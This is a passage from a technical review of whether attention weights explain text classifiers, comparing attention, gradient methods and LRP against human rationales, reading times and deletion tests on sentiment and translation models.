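On the film reviews, even the best method recovers little of what people marked. This may be partly because annotators were free to leave evidence unmarked, and partly because the reviews are long. On the tweets, annotators marked about half the words on average, so ranking words at random already does well.

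The signed and unsigned versions of gradient × input differ from each other more than some separate methods do, so poor agreement between "gradients" and human rationales or eye movements may only reflect which version a study used.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested models with random parameters, a control that Wu and colleagues' lexicon study lacked. On these models, the best version of gradient × input scored .499 on tweets and .079 on film reviews, no better than a random order. The method's agreement with people therefore comes from what BERT learned in training. In their table, the convolutional network agreed with people more than BERT did on tweets, with a best score of .816 against .774, although BERT was the more accurate classifier. This contradicts their statement that the convolutional network always agreed less with people than BERT did.

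Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and faithfulness are separate properties. For BERT on film reviews, gradient × input agreed best with people, but masking words in the order it ranked them did worse in a deletion test than masking them in a random order (50.2 compared with 49.3, where lower is better).

Their procedure also raises a problem for testing attention. They calculate each method's scores for the correct label, even when the model predicted another one, because the annotators' highlights support the correct label. Unlike gradient and leave-one-out scores, attention weights do not change with the label, so when the model is wrong, the procedure compares them with a rationale for a label the model did not predict.

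### Attention and reading times

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, used ZuCo, a public eye-movement dataset. In one part, 12 native English speakers read 400 SST sentences. In another, they looked for stated relations between entities such as people and places in 407 Wikipedia sentences. The researchers averaged the total time that the 12 readers' eyes rested on each word (total fixation time), then calculated rank correlations between these averages and scores from several models.

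Two baselines used no attention. One was word frequency in a large collection of British English, with rarer words scoring higher. The other was E-Z Reader, a psychological model of reading that simulates fixations from word predictability and rules about how eyes move.

| Score | Sentiment | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | .66 | .41 |
| E-Z Reader | .65 | .51 |
| BERT, flow from the last layer | .62 | .56 |
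| BERT, flow from the first layer | .62 | .55 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, flow from the last layer | .62 | .56 |
| RoBERTa, flow from the last layer | .51 | .41 |
| Convolutional network with LRP | .27 | .14 |
| BERT, average attention in the last layer | .14 | .11 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, average attention in the last layer | .09 | .10 |

The last layer's weights barely correlate with reading times, as one would expect if its positions no longer represent single words. Attention flow correlates much better, which Brandl and colleagues take as evidence that an explanation has to trace attention through the layers.

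In their table, flow from the first layer does as well as flow from the last. With only one layer, there is nothing to trace, because the maximum flow from a position to a word is the adjusted weight between them. The gain may therefore come simply from including the first layer, whose weights apply directly to words, rather than from tracing. Correlating reading times with the plain average of the first layer's weights would help decide between the two explanations.

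Word frequency could also explain some or all of the 0.62 correlation between attention flow and reading times. People look longer at rare words, and attention flow may favour rare words for unrelated reasons. Holding frequency constant would reduce the correlation to 0.29 if the rank correlation between flow and frequency were 0.7, and to zero if it were 0.94. Brandl and colleagues do not report this control.

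The results for separate parts of speech suggest that the common factor is crude. On the sentiment sentences, BERT's flow correlated with fixation times at only .16 among nouns, .16 among verbs and .12 among proper nouns. Much of the overall correlation must therefore come from differences between kinds of words, such as people's short looks at *the* and *of*. The E-Z Reader's correlations were far more even across parts of speech. It also did better than BERT on all but the words that are easiest to predict from the preceding ones.

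Fine-tuning on sentiment did not change the correlation between attention flow and reading times. Flow may not respond to what the model learns about the task, but the reading times could also contain little about sentiment. According to Zhao and colleagues, participants read the 400 sentences normally and were asked to rate the film after only 47 of them, so they did not have to decide anything about the rest.

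A small comparison supports the view that these models match general reading habits. ZuCo includes 48 Wikipedia sentences that people read both normally and while looking for relations. BERT's attention flow correlated with reading times at .69 for normal reading and .62 for the relation search. The two sets of human reading times correlated at only .72, so the task changed how people read and made their reading times less similar to BERT's attention flow.

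### Which words restore the prediction

Brandl and colleagues also tested whether the words people look at longest are the words a classifier needs. They gave a fine-tuned BERT the words of each text in order of importance, a few at a time, and recorded the probability of the correct label. This probability should rise quickly if the order is good.

On the sentiment task, the best orders for adding words came from layer-wise relevance propagation scores for the convolutional network and a small attention network, both trained on the task from scratch. Ordering words by human reading times worked about as well as using the E-Z Reader. Adding words by frequency did worse than adding them at random, even though frequency was among the best predictors of where people look.

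The convolutional network's scores correlated only .27 with reading times, although the researchers had chosen one of its LRP settings to maximize this correlation. Yet its ranking of words was among the most useful to BERT. It placed more adjectives first, while other methods tended to start with nouns, and it concentrated its scores on fewer words. This makes sense for a film review, where *charming* may determine the sentiment although readers look longer at an unfamiliar director's name.

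The order that worked best came from a different model than the one being tested, so the experiment measures which words are informative for BERT and does not show that LRP explains BERT. It is still a clear case where resemblance to human reading does not match usefulness for the prediction.

### Gaze and sentiment words in a one-layer model

Zhao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a simpler model. To get one attention weight per word, they used a single attention layer directly on word embeddings, with no transformer or recurrent network. They compared its attention weights with human reading data from ZuCo's sentiment sentences and from a second dataset of 392 texts, in which seven readers labelled every text as positive or negative.

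In ZuCo, about half of the four words with the most attention were also among the four that readers fixated on longest or most often. In the second dataset, the overlap was about 40%. Two random selections of four words from a 19-word sentence would overlap by about 21%. Adjectives were overrepresented among both the most attended and the most fixated words. In ZuCo, they were 1.67 times as common among the three most attended words as in the sentence as a whole, and 2.07 times as common among the three words with the longest total fixation. In the second dataset, the ratios were 2.87 for attention and 1.76 for fixation.

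The researchers also marked sentiment words with the HowNet dictionary. In the second dataset, the model gave more attention than readers did to negative words in negative texts and to positive words in positive texts. In ZuCo, readers focused more on sentiment words than the model did when the text was neutral or positive. Attention in both datasets exceeded a random baseline. These findings agree with the lexicon results for LAT but come from a model whose weights need no tracing.

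Its simplicity also limits what the agreement can show. Before the softmax, a word's score in this model depends only on its own embedding:

$$s(x_i)=v^{\top}\tanh(x_i)$$

The vector v is the same for every text, so *dull* gets the same score in *incredibly dull* and in *not dull*. If one word gets more attention than another in one sentence, it also does so in every other sentence that contains both. The attention layer is in effect a learned list of word scores, so a match with a sentiment dictionary is less surprising than it would be in a transformer.

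The reported correlations with gaze also need careful interpretation, because Zhao and colleagues took the absolute value of the correlation in each sentence before averaging. If attention ranked the words in a sentence in exactly the opposite order from readers' gaze, that sentence would count as perfect agreement. In their control, attention had an average correlation with random values of .22 in ZuCo and .20 in the second dataset. Both averages should be close to zero without the absolute values.

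They conclude that attention focuses on important words, as human readers do, but sometimes focuses on the wrong ones. Calling those words wrong assumes that human gaze is the correct answer, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg reject for tests of faithfulness.

### Human rationales as evidence about a model

Carton and colleagues tested this assumption by treating human rationales as if they were a model's explanations. On six datasets, they checked whether a model made nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone as from the full text, a property known as sufficiency. They also checked whether the prediction changed when they removed the rationale. Human rationales often did poorly on these tests.

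In one case, a man *sits* on a couch in the first sentence and is *laying* down in the second. The annotator marked these two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. The model's sufficiency score was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two words alone did almost nothing to preserve its prediction.

More accurate models were not closer to people in this respect. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for two much simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. Removing the marked words changed RoBERTa's predictions more, however, so it depended more on those words than the simpler models did. RoBERTa's scores also kept shifting during training after its accuracy had stabilised, so the fit between a rationale and a model can depend on when training stops.

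The two film datasets gave different results. For SST, RoBERTa was less accurate when it received only the rationales, although Carton and colleagues had used their rule to derive these from phrase ratings. For the full-length reviews, giving it only the rationales could improve accuracy. These rationales also stayed largely sufficient when the researchers randomly removed some of their words. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, and a reviewer who dislikes a film does usually say so several times.

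Low agreement between attention and human rationales is ambiguous because a review can contain several phrases that each justify the same label. If an annotator marks *tedious* in the first paragraph and the model relies on *a waste of time* in the last, an attention chart that highlights the last paragraph would be accurate but score badly on agreement. High agreement is ambiguous too, because a chart may highlight *tedious* even though the model relied on the last paragraph.

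Annotators also disagree among themselves. Brandl and Eberle collected rationales for claims about climate change, and the average kappa between pairs of their three annotators was only .36. For another dataset, of news articles about forced labour, two annotators' selections overlapped by .73 (words both selected divided by words either selected). An attention method can hardly be expected to match one annotator better than a second annotator does, so its scores are difficult to interpret without knowing how well annotators agree on the same texts.

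### Plausibility as a goal

Agreement with people may be valuable even if it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues assume that users find explanations easier to understand when they resemble human reasoning. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) argue in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* that if two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to human reasoning may be preferable.

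Jacovi and Goldberg objected in 2021 that designing explanations to be plausible is ethically doubtful, since a method that aims to convince people may give them false reasons for a model's decision. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the model rather than the explanation method, so that the model relies more on the words people consider relevant. An explanation of the new model could then be both plausible and faithful.

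Their training combines the usual loss for wrong labels with a second loss that compares the human rationale r with other words from the same text:

$$-\log\frac{e^{g(r)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{g(s_j)}}$$

The term g is the model's raw score for the correct class. The sets s₁ to s_m include the rationale and, in the main experiments, two random selections of words. The loss is small when the rationale supports the correct class much more strongly than the random selections do. The researchers varied the weights of the two losses and looked for models that were accurate and plausible, using LIME as the main explanation method.

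The trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human rationales was small for language models. With DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, agreement rose by 1.1 percentage points on hate speech and 0.5 on film reviews, while accuracy fell by 0.8 and 0.3 points. On tweets, both rose, agreement by 1.3 points and accuracy by 0.1. The trade-off was larger for a simpler model based on word counts, which gained 7.0 points of agreement on hate speech but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. Resck and colleagues chose these models by eye from plots of test results, so the smallest gains may partly reflect the selection.

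In these experiments, only the final classification layer of the language models was trained. The attention weights below it therefore stayed the same while the predictions and LIME explanations moved towards the rationales. LAT or attention rollout through those layers would have shown no change.

Other researchers train the attention weights to match human data. BERT-HateXplain, a hate speech classifier from 2021, adds a loss that pulls the last layer's attention towards human rationales. In Resck and colleagues' comparison, it was slightly more accurate than their own model (67.5% against 66.5%), but its LIME explanations agreed slightly less with people (72.0 against 73.0). Zhao and colleagues used gaze in a similar way and report better sentiment classification. After such training, agreement between attention and human judgement shows that the extra loss worked, so it is no longer independent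 evidence that the weights explain the predictions.

### Rationales that language models state themselves

Language models that follow instructions can name the words behind their answers, which offers a new alternative to attention and other attribution methods. Brandl and Eberle asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, to classify texts and list the relevant words. They compared the lists with human rationales and with two attribution methods, gradient × input and LRP, but did not test attention weights.

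On English SST sentences, kappa between models and people was mostly between .4 and .6. It was lower for the news articles (.12 to .48) and lowest for the climate claims (.12 to .24). The researchers calculated kappa only for texts the models classified correctly, so the figures exclude the mistakes a developer would most want to understand. They also warn that the models have probably seen SST in training and may have seen annotations for it.

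Plausible lists are not necessarily faithful, so Brandl and Eberle masked the listed words and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the first 5–10% of tokens had the largest effect when the words came from the models' own lists. Those lists were at least as effective as the human rationales. LRP came closer to them than gradient × input did.

The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker at the start of the input. The model may need this marker to process the text, but it contains no evidence about a film. Attention probably has the same weakness, since the first token is often an attention sink.

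The comparison also favoured the models' lists because of how their words were ordered. The lists were unranked, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by repeatedly choosing the word whose removal lowered the model's preference most. They ordered the human rationales the same way, but used the rankings that gradient × input and LRP produced. Masking the models' listed words in random order had a weaker effect, so part of the lists' advantage came from the ordering procedure.

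## Whether removing the highlighted words changes the prediction

If a classifier relied on *dull* to judge a review, removing *dull* should change its output. Deletion tests apply this idea to a whole ranking of words, using only the model's own output as the standard. In BERT-style encoders, attention traced through the layers has done worse on these tests than gradient-based methods. But in a 2026 comparison on sentiment, plain last-layer attention did better than the standard gradient methods in two larger generative models.

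### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

A deletion test removes words from the top of a ranking downwards, or replaces them with a neutral token, and records the output after each step. The faster the original prediction collapses, the better the ranking. The ERASER benchmark popularised two summary measures. If f_c(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

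$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus r)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f_c(x)-f_c(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction's probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, so higher values are better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower values are better. Some researchers, including Carton and colleagues, rescale sufficiency so that higher values are better.

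Suppose a classifier gives *the plot is never dull* a 0.90 probability of being positive. One method ranks *dull* first and *plot* second, and another ranks *never* first and *dull* second. The table shows invented outputs for the shortened texts.

| | Ranking *dull*, *plot* | Ranking *never*, *dull* |
|---|---|---|
| Without the top word | *the plot is never*: 0.45 | *the plot is dull*: 0.05 |
| Without the top two | *the is never*: 0.40 | *the plot is*: 0.55 |
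| Only the top two | *plot dull*: 0.10 | *never dull*: 0.85 |

With one word removed, comprehensiveness is 0.45 for the first ranking and 0.85 for the second. With two words removed, it is 0.50 and 0.35, so the first ranking looks better. The second ranking's score falls because removing *never* turns praise into a complaint, but removing *dull* as well leaves a neutral fragment. Averaging over both cut-offs gives 0.475 and 0.60, which restores the sensible order, with the second ranking ahead. Sufficiency for two words separates the rankings, at 0.80 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Comprehensiveness is unreliable here because the effect of each word depends on the other, and deletion tests rely on words contributing independently.

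### LAT on BERT

Wu and Ong ran a deletion test on LAT the year after the lexicon study. They fine-tuned BERT separately on four sentiment datasets, then deleted words from the test texts that it classified correctly. They ordered the deletions by scores from gradient sensitivity, gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or LAT, and used a random order as the baseline.

On all four datasets, accuracy fell similarly when words were deleted in the order given by the two gradient methods and LRP. When words were deleted in LAT's order, accuracy stayed close to the curve for random deletion. Wu and Ong concluded that LAT may be ineffective at finding the relevant words within a text.

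The test somewhat favours the other three methods, because they work backwards from the model's output and LAT does not. It is also coarse, since on a two-class task a deletion that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves accuracy unchanged. But these limitations apply equally to the random order, so they do not explain why LAT barely beat it.

LAT did better on stability, which Wu and Ong tested by fine-tuning BERT a second time from a different random initialisation and correlating the two sets of scores.

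| Dataset | BERT's accuracy | Gradient sensitivity | Gradient × input | LRP | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, film review sentences | 56.9% | .91 | .91 | .89 | .85 |
| SemEval, tweets | 74.2% | .89 | .88 | .83 | .81 |
| IMDb, full film reviews | 89.0% | .81 | .82 | .81 | .79 |
| Yelp, restaurant reviews | 66.0% | .83 | .86 | .79 | .73 |

LAT was the least stable method on every dataset, though never by much. Its average scores for words in all four datasets also correlated strongly between datasets, which surprised Wu and Ong given the deletion results.

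A method can score words consistently without identifying the ones whose removal changes the prediction. Scoring words by length, for example, would give identical results in every training run and on every dataset, but long words do not reliably determine the label. Both training runs start from the same pretrained BERT, so LAT's scores may be stable because much of the attention comes from pretraining rather than from the sentiment labels.

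The correlations across datasets use a word's average score over all its occurrences, whereas deletion depends on how the words rank within each text. In SST-5, the five words with the highest average LAT scores were *repetitive*, *in*, *disturbing*, *lacks* and *stupid*. The lowest were fragments such as *el*, *des* and *lo*, which BERT's tokeniser produces when it splits rarer words. For tweets, the top five were *in*, *undertaker*, *to*, *fleetwood* and *excited*. A method that gives fragments low scores in every dataset will produce consistent averages, but that consistency doesn't help much in ranking the ordinary words of a review.

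The lexicon result for the 2020 model is compatible with deletion results close to random for the same reason. A word's emotional strength explained about 2% of the variation in its average attention in film reviews. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, the more emotional of two random words would have the higher average attention about 55% of the time. A relationship this weak can be statistically significant across 2,335 words, but it would hardly improve on a random order within a single sentence.

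Wu and Ong did not repeat the test on the 2020 model, and the differences matter for tracing. BERT has twelve layers of twelve heads, compared with six layers of eight, and comes pretrained. It also lacks the local attention layer that gave LAT its starting weights. The 2021 version of LAT starts with one unit of relevance for the whole text and passes it down by the rule

$$R^{\,i\leftarrow j}=\sum_h A^{(h)}R^{\,j(h)}$$

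where A⁽ʰ⁾ is the attention weight in head h. As printed, the rule adds up the heads at every step, whereas the 2020 rule kept each head's trace separate down to the words. It does not specify how a position's total is shared among the heads of the next layer.

Both versions ignore the residual connections. This matters more in a deeper model, where a trace without them may soon stop depending on which top-layer position it started from. The near-random curves are therefore strong evidence against LAT on BERT, but a trace that includes the residual connections might do better.

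### Rollout and flow compared with blanking

Abnar and Zuidema included the residual term in rollout and flow, and compared both with the effect of blanking words. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After *the key to the cabinets*, for example, the verb must be singular because the subject is *key*. The task is useful for testing explanations because grammar determines which word should matter, and the model was right 96% of the time.

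To measure each token's importance, the researchers replaced each token in turn with a token for unknown words and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated rank correlations between these changes and the attention scores of the classification token, an extra token whose top-layer vector feeds the classifier. The table gives averages over 2,000 sentences, with attention traced from each layer down to the words.

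| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | .69 | .10 | −.11 | −.09 | .20 | .29 |
| Rollout | .32 | .38 | .51 | .62 | .70 | .71 |
| Flow | .32 | .44 | .70 | .70 | .71 | .70 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow agree with blanking far better than raw attention does. But agreement for raw attention in the first layer reaches .69, almost as high as for rollout through all six layers. Similarly, in Brandl and colleagues' comparison with reading times, flow from the first layer did as well as flow from the last.

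The first column also shows a problem with the measure. In the first layer, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the residual term, which halves every weight and adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight on itself. The order of the other tokens stays the same, so the drop from .69 to .32 must come from the changed rank of the classification token, which is not a word. One token can have an effect this large in a short sentence. Moving one token from last place to first in an otherwise perfect ranking of 15 lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.63. The classification token's share of its own score shrinks as attention is traced through more layers, so part of rollout's rise from .32 to .71 may come from this token falling in the ranking. Leaving it out of the correlations would show how much tracing improves the order of the words.

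The results for sentiment were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients on 100 sentences, using a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2. At the last layer, the average correlation was .09 for raw attention, .13 for rollout and .14 for flow. The correlations for individual sentences varied by about .2 around these averages, so the advantage of rollout and flow could easily be noise.

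Using gradients as the standard cannot explain the low figures, because the last layer's correlations with gradients on the verb task were .46, .54 and .61. However, both the task and the model changed. A verb's number usually depends on one noun, while a film review may contain several words that affect the verdict, and DistilBERT is a pretrained model rather than a small encoder trained for one task. Jain and Wallace had also found, in recurrent classifiers, that attention agrees poorly with gradients. A low correlation with gradients doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong, so testing both on the same deletions is more informative.

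### Propagating relevance with constant attention weights

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) ran such a comparison in *XAI for Transformers* while trying to fix gradient × input for transformers. They start from conservation, the requirement that the input words' scores add up to the output score they explain. Gradient × input violates this requirement in two parts of the network.

One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides them by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by 1.01 leaves its output practically unchanged. The sum of gradient × input measures the effect of exactly this kind of uniform stretch, so it is close to zero regardless of how much relevance R has arrived from above:

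$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\operatorname{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here x and y are the inputs and outputs of the normalisation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about 0.001% of the total remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones almost cancel.

Gradient × input also has a problem in the attention heads. A token affects a head's output through the content it supplies and through the attention weights, which the head computes from the tokens. Gradient × input counts both effects. When the attention scores vary together with the content, as they usually do, the relevance assigned to the head's inputs doesn't match the relevance assigned to its output, so the explanation overstates the contribution of some heads and understates that of others.

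Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants while they compute the explanation. The attention head then becomes a weighted sum, and LRP can divide relevance by its usual rule:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

where p_ij is the attention weight that position j gives to token i. Suppose a position gives the full stop a weight of 0.8 and *bad* a weight of 0.2, but the full stop supplies a content of 0.1 and *bad* a content of 2. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.40, so *bad* receives 83% of the relevance. LAT would pass only 20% to *bad*. In practice, a programmer only has to stop the software from differentiating through the two constants and then run ordinary gradient × input.

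Conservation alone does not make an explanation faithful, because a method could satisfy it by giving the entire output score to the first word. Ali and colleagues therefore tested the rules by changing the input. In the activation test, they started from a text of unknown-word tokens and restored the real words, the most relevant first. They measured the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, so higher is better. In the pruning test, they blanked the least relevant words first and measured the squared change in the model's output, so lower is better. The results for SST-2 were as follows.

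| Method | Activation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | 3.97 |
| Last-layer attention | .712 | 2.56 |
| Attention flow | .711 | 2.52 |
| Attention rollout | .713 | 2.43 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | .821 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × input | .847 | 2.10 |
| LRP, constant attention weights only | .855 | 2.02 |
| LRP, constant normalisation only | .907 | 1.78 |
| LRP, both constant | .908 | 1.56 |

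In the activation test, attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers, performs barely better than the last layer's weights alone. Its improvement over a random order is a fifth of the best method's in that test and nearly two thirds in the pruning test. Attention seems much better at identifying words that matter little to the prediction than at identifying the few that matter most. A method that only gave low scores to articles and punctuation would show the same imbalance.

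Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, discards negative products and combines the layers in a way similar to rollout. Its scores therefore depend on the predicted class. On SST-2, it closed much of the gap to gradient × input. On the longer IMDb reviews, it did much better than rollout in activation (.872 against .738) but worse in pruning (1.63 against 1.04).

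Most of LRP's gain on SST-2 comes from the normalisation rule. Adding the attention rule raises the activation score by only .001, although it makes a clearer difference in pruning. So the main fault of gradient × input in this model has little to do with attention.

Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs, so each word got a positive or negative score. Names such as *lee*, *barry* and *coen* pushed the prediction towards positive, while *chan*, *castro* and *saddam hussein* pushed it towards negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names.

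Because the rule holds the attention weights constant, it assigns no relevance to a word's effect on them. In *never dull*, for example, the word *never* may matter partly because it changes how much attention other positions give to *dull*. *AttnLRP*, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues published in 2024, removes this restriction. It divides the relevance of each product between the attention weight and the value vector, then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A word can therefore receive relevance for redirecting attention as well as for supplying content. The paper applies the method to large generative models as well as encoders.

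### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that researchers should prefer saliency methods (gradient-based attribution, LRP and leave-one-out). They observed that papers presenting attention as an explanation often don't state its purpose. In most cases, the implied purpose is to show a model developer which input words were most relevant to a prediction. Saliency methods address this directly because they relate the output to the input through the whole network. Attention provides one weight per token, which is convenient but gives no reason to expect that the weight measures relevance.

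They object to using attention weights in place of a method designed to measure relevance to a prediction. They accept studying attention to understand attention itself, since someone who wants to know how a translation model aligns words, or what a particular head has learned, needs the weights.

The SST-2 results support this recommendation for encoders, but saliency methods are a broad category. Gradient × input worked well on IMDb in Wu and Ong's test, but did slightly worse than a random order in Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test on long film reviews. Ali and colleagues' analysis of normalisation shows how a method can follow the whole computation and still distort it. The argument is a reason to look for a better method than attention, but each candidate still needs testing on the model being explained.

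### Unnatural inputs and the amount of text retained

Deletion tests have the same weakness as leave-one-out, as Bastings and Filippova also pointed out. A fragment such as *the is never* may change the output because it is unnatural, regardless of how important the missing words are.

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024 that uses each word's score as the probability of keeping it. Over many random trials, a word with a score of 0.7 keeps its embedding in 70%, and the test replaces its embedding with zeros in the rest. The test measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those for the full text.

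Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that methods can do better on this test by giving high scores to everything. On IMDb reviews, last-layer attention retained 17 words on average and the gradient methods 18 to 21, while random scores retained 80. The random scores accordingly did better on the sufficiency measure, where higher is better, at .132 compared with .052 for attention and at most .089 for the gradient methods.

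Their correction raises every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that each method retains the same expected fraction π of the m words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.09, the original test retains 45% on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, and the test retains 60%. Repeating this for values of π between 0.05 and 0.95 gives a curve for each method, and the area under the curve is the method's final score.

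The correction makes the comparison fairer, but on SST-2 the comprehensiveness version still ranks random scores above all eight attribution methods in one of the two models tested and above seven of the eight in the other. Random scores should rank last, and they do so only under the sufficiency version. Huang and Chan also note that most methods gain an advantage over random scores only when the test keeps more than half of the words. They acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still differ from any input the model receives from natural text.

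They also ran an ordinary deletion test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open generative models from 2024 that answered each prompt with a label. They deleted 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the label changed. A larger area under the resulting curve is better.

| | SST-2, Llama | SST-2, Mistral | IMDb, Llama | IMDb, Mistral | BoolQ, Llama | BoolQ, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
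| Last-layer attention | .331 | .355 | .257 | .272 | .239 | .278 |
| Best of four gradient methods | .306 | .301 | .196 | .197 | .296 | .306 |
| Random order | .287 | .290 | .177 | .189 | .229 | .234 |

On both sentiment datasets, last-layer attention did better than gradient sensitivity, gradient × input and two related methods. It did worse than the gradient methods on BoolQ, where the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. Inserting words instead of deleting them gave the same ranking on all three datasets.

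This contradicts the pattern in encoders, and differences in the methods and models may explain it. The study includes no version of LRP, and its gradient methods lack the corrections that made the largest difference in Ali and colleagues' tests. Plain gradient sensitivity did worse than a random order on SST-2 in both models. The models also produce the label at the last position of the prompt, so the last layer's attention from that position feeds directly into the answer. The result is good evidence that raw attention can provide a useful ranking of words for sentiment in such models, but it does not show that attention would beat the best available attribution method.

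A second version of Huang and Chan's soft test separates two effects of removing a word. Normally, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text, so the output changes both because content is missing and because attention shifts. In the second version, the model reuses the weights from the original text, so only the missing content can change the output. Several methods then consistently outperformed raw attention. Huang and Chan conclude that some words receive attention without having much effect on the output. Attention may therefore do well in ordinary deletion tests partly because removing the words it highlights changes where the model attends.

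### Attention maps as help for a translation model

Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to another model. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) did this with a trained teacher and an untrained student in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They used attention and seven other methods to map how much each source word mattered for each word of the translation. They then combined each map with the attention scores in the student's encoder and measured how much the student's translations improved.

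BLEU measures translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. The following results are for German to English and use maps from the Marian-MT translation system, with the best of four ways of combining them with the student's scores. In the right-hand column, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of the human one.

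| Map given to the student | Human translation | Teacher's translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 66.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 |

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change. Value zeroing and attention helped the student most on French and Arabic as well. Random maps lowered the score by two to three points, so the gains depend on what the maps contain.

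These gains do not mean that attention explained the teacher's output better. The researchers computed every map with the target translation already known, and the student received the map during testing too. Because a map has a column for each target word, it shows how long the translation is and which source words belong together, which gives the student part of the answer. Training on the teacher's own translations brings the test closer to the teacher's behaviour, but the student still receives this information.

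The procedure also suits attention because it inserts every map into an attention layer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the maps and checked whether it recovered the three most important source words for each target word. Its success correlated at .88 to .97 with the student's BLEU scores across methods. The maps that helped the student most were therefore the ones a transformer could easily reproduce, which does not show whether deleting the highlighted words would change the teacher's translation.

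How useful the attention maps appear depends on which teacher they come from, how they are combined, and where they are inserted. Maps from mBART, a larger teacher, lowered the German–English score with three of the four ways of combining them, apparently because mBART gives most of its attention to the last source token. Translation quality fell for all three languages when the researchers inserted Marian-MT's maps where the student's decoder reads the source sentence, instead of in the encoder. They suspect that the maps misled the student whenever its translation differed from the one used to compute them.

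## Whether different attention weights could give the same prediction

Some experiments change the attention weights and keep the text fixed, unlike deletion tests, to see whether the prediction changes. If a classifier would label *It's definitely not dull* the same way with most of its attention on the full stop, a chart that highlights *dull* is at best one of several possible explanations of the prediction. Researchers usually found such alternative weights easily in recurrent sentiment classifiers. They disagree about whether this discredits attention as an explanation, because a trained model might never produce those weights. For transformers, whether different weights can give the same prediction also depends on the length of the text.

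### One prediction from many sets of weights

In the recurrent design that Jain and Wallace studied, the prediction depends on a weighted sum of state vectors. Moving the output parameters θ inside the sum turns each state h into a single score s:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t s_t\right),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

The weights therefore affect the prediction only through the weighted average of the scores. Suppose the scores at the three positions of *a bad film* are −2, −3 and −4. The score at *film* can be the lowest because the state there includes information from *bad*. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average of −3, so the predicted probability that the phrase is positive is 0.05. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the same average and the same probability, although *bad* now has no weight.

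Since T weights must add up to 1, only T − 1 of them can be chosen freely, and keeping the weighted average constant leaves T − 2 free dimensions. That is 17 for an average SST sentence of 19 words and 177 for an average IMDb review of 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, make a similar point about two-class models, whose output is a single number, and find it unsurprising that alternative weights exist. How different the alternatives can be depends on the scores. If one position has a much lower score than the others and the average is close to that score, most of the weight has to stay there. If all the scores are similar, almost any weights will give about the same prediction.

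### Correlation, shuffling and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace expected attention weights that explain a prediction to agree with other measures of importance. They also expected different weights to lead to different predictions. To test the first expectation, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between attention and two other importance scores for each text. They used a recurrent network that processes text in both directions and, for comparison, an averaging encoder that processes each word separately.

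| Texts | Gradients, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradients, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, predicted negative | .40 | .34 | .69 |
| SST, predicted positive | .38 | .33 | .69 |
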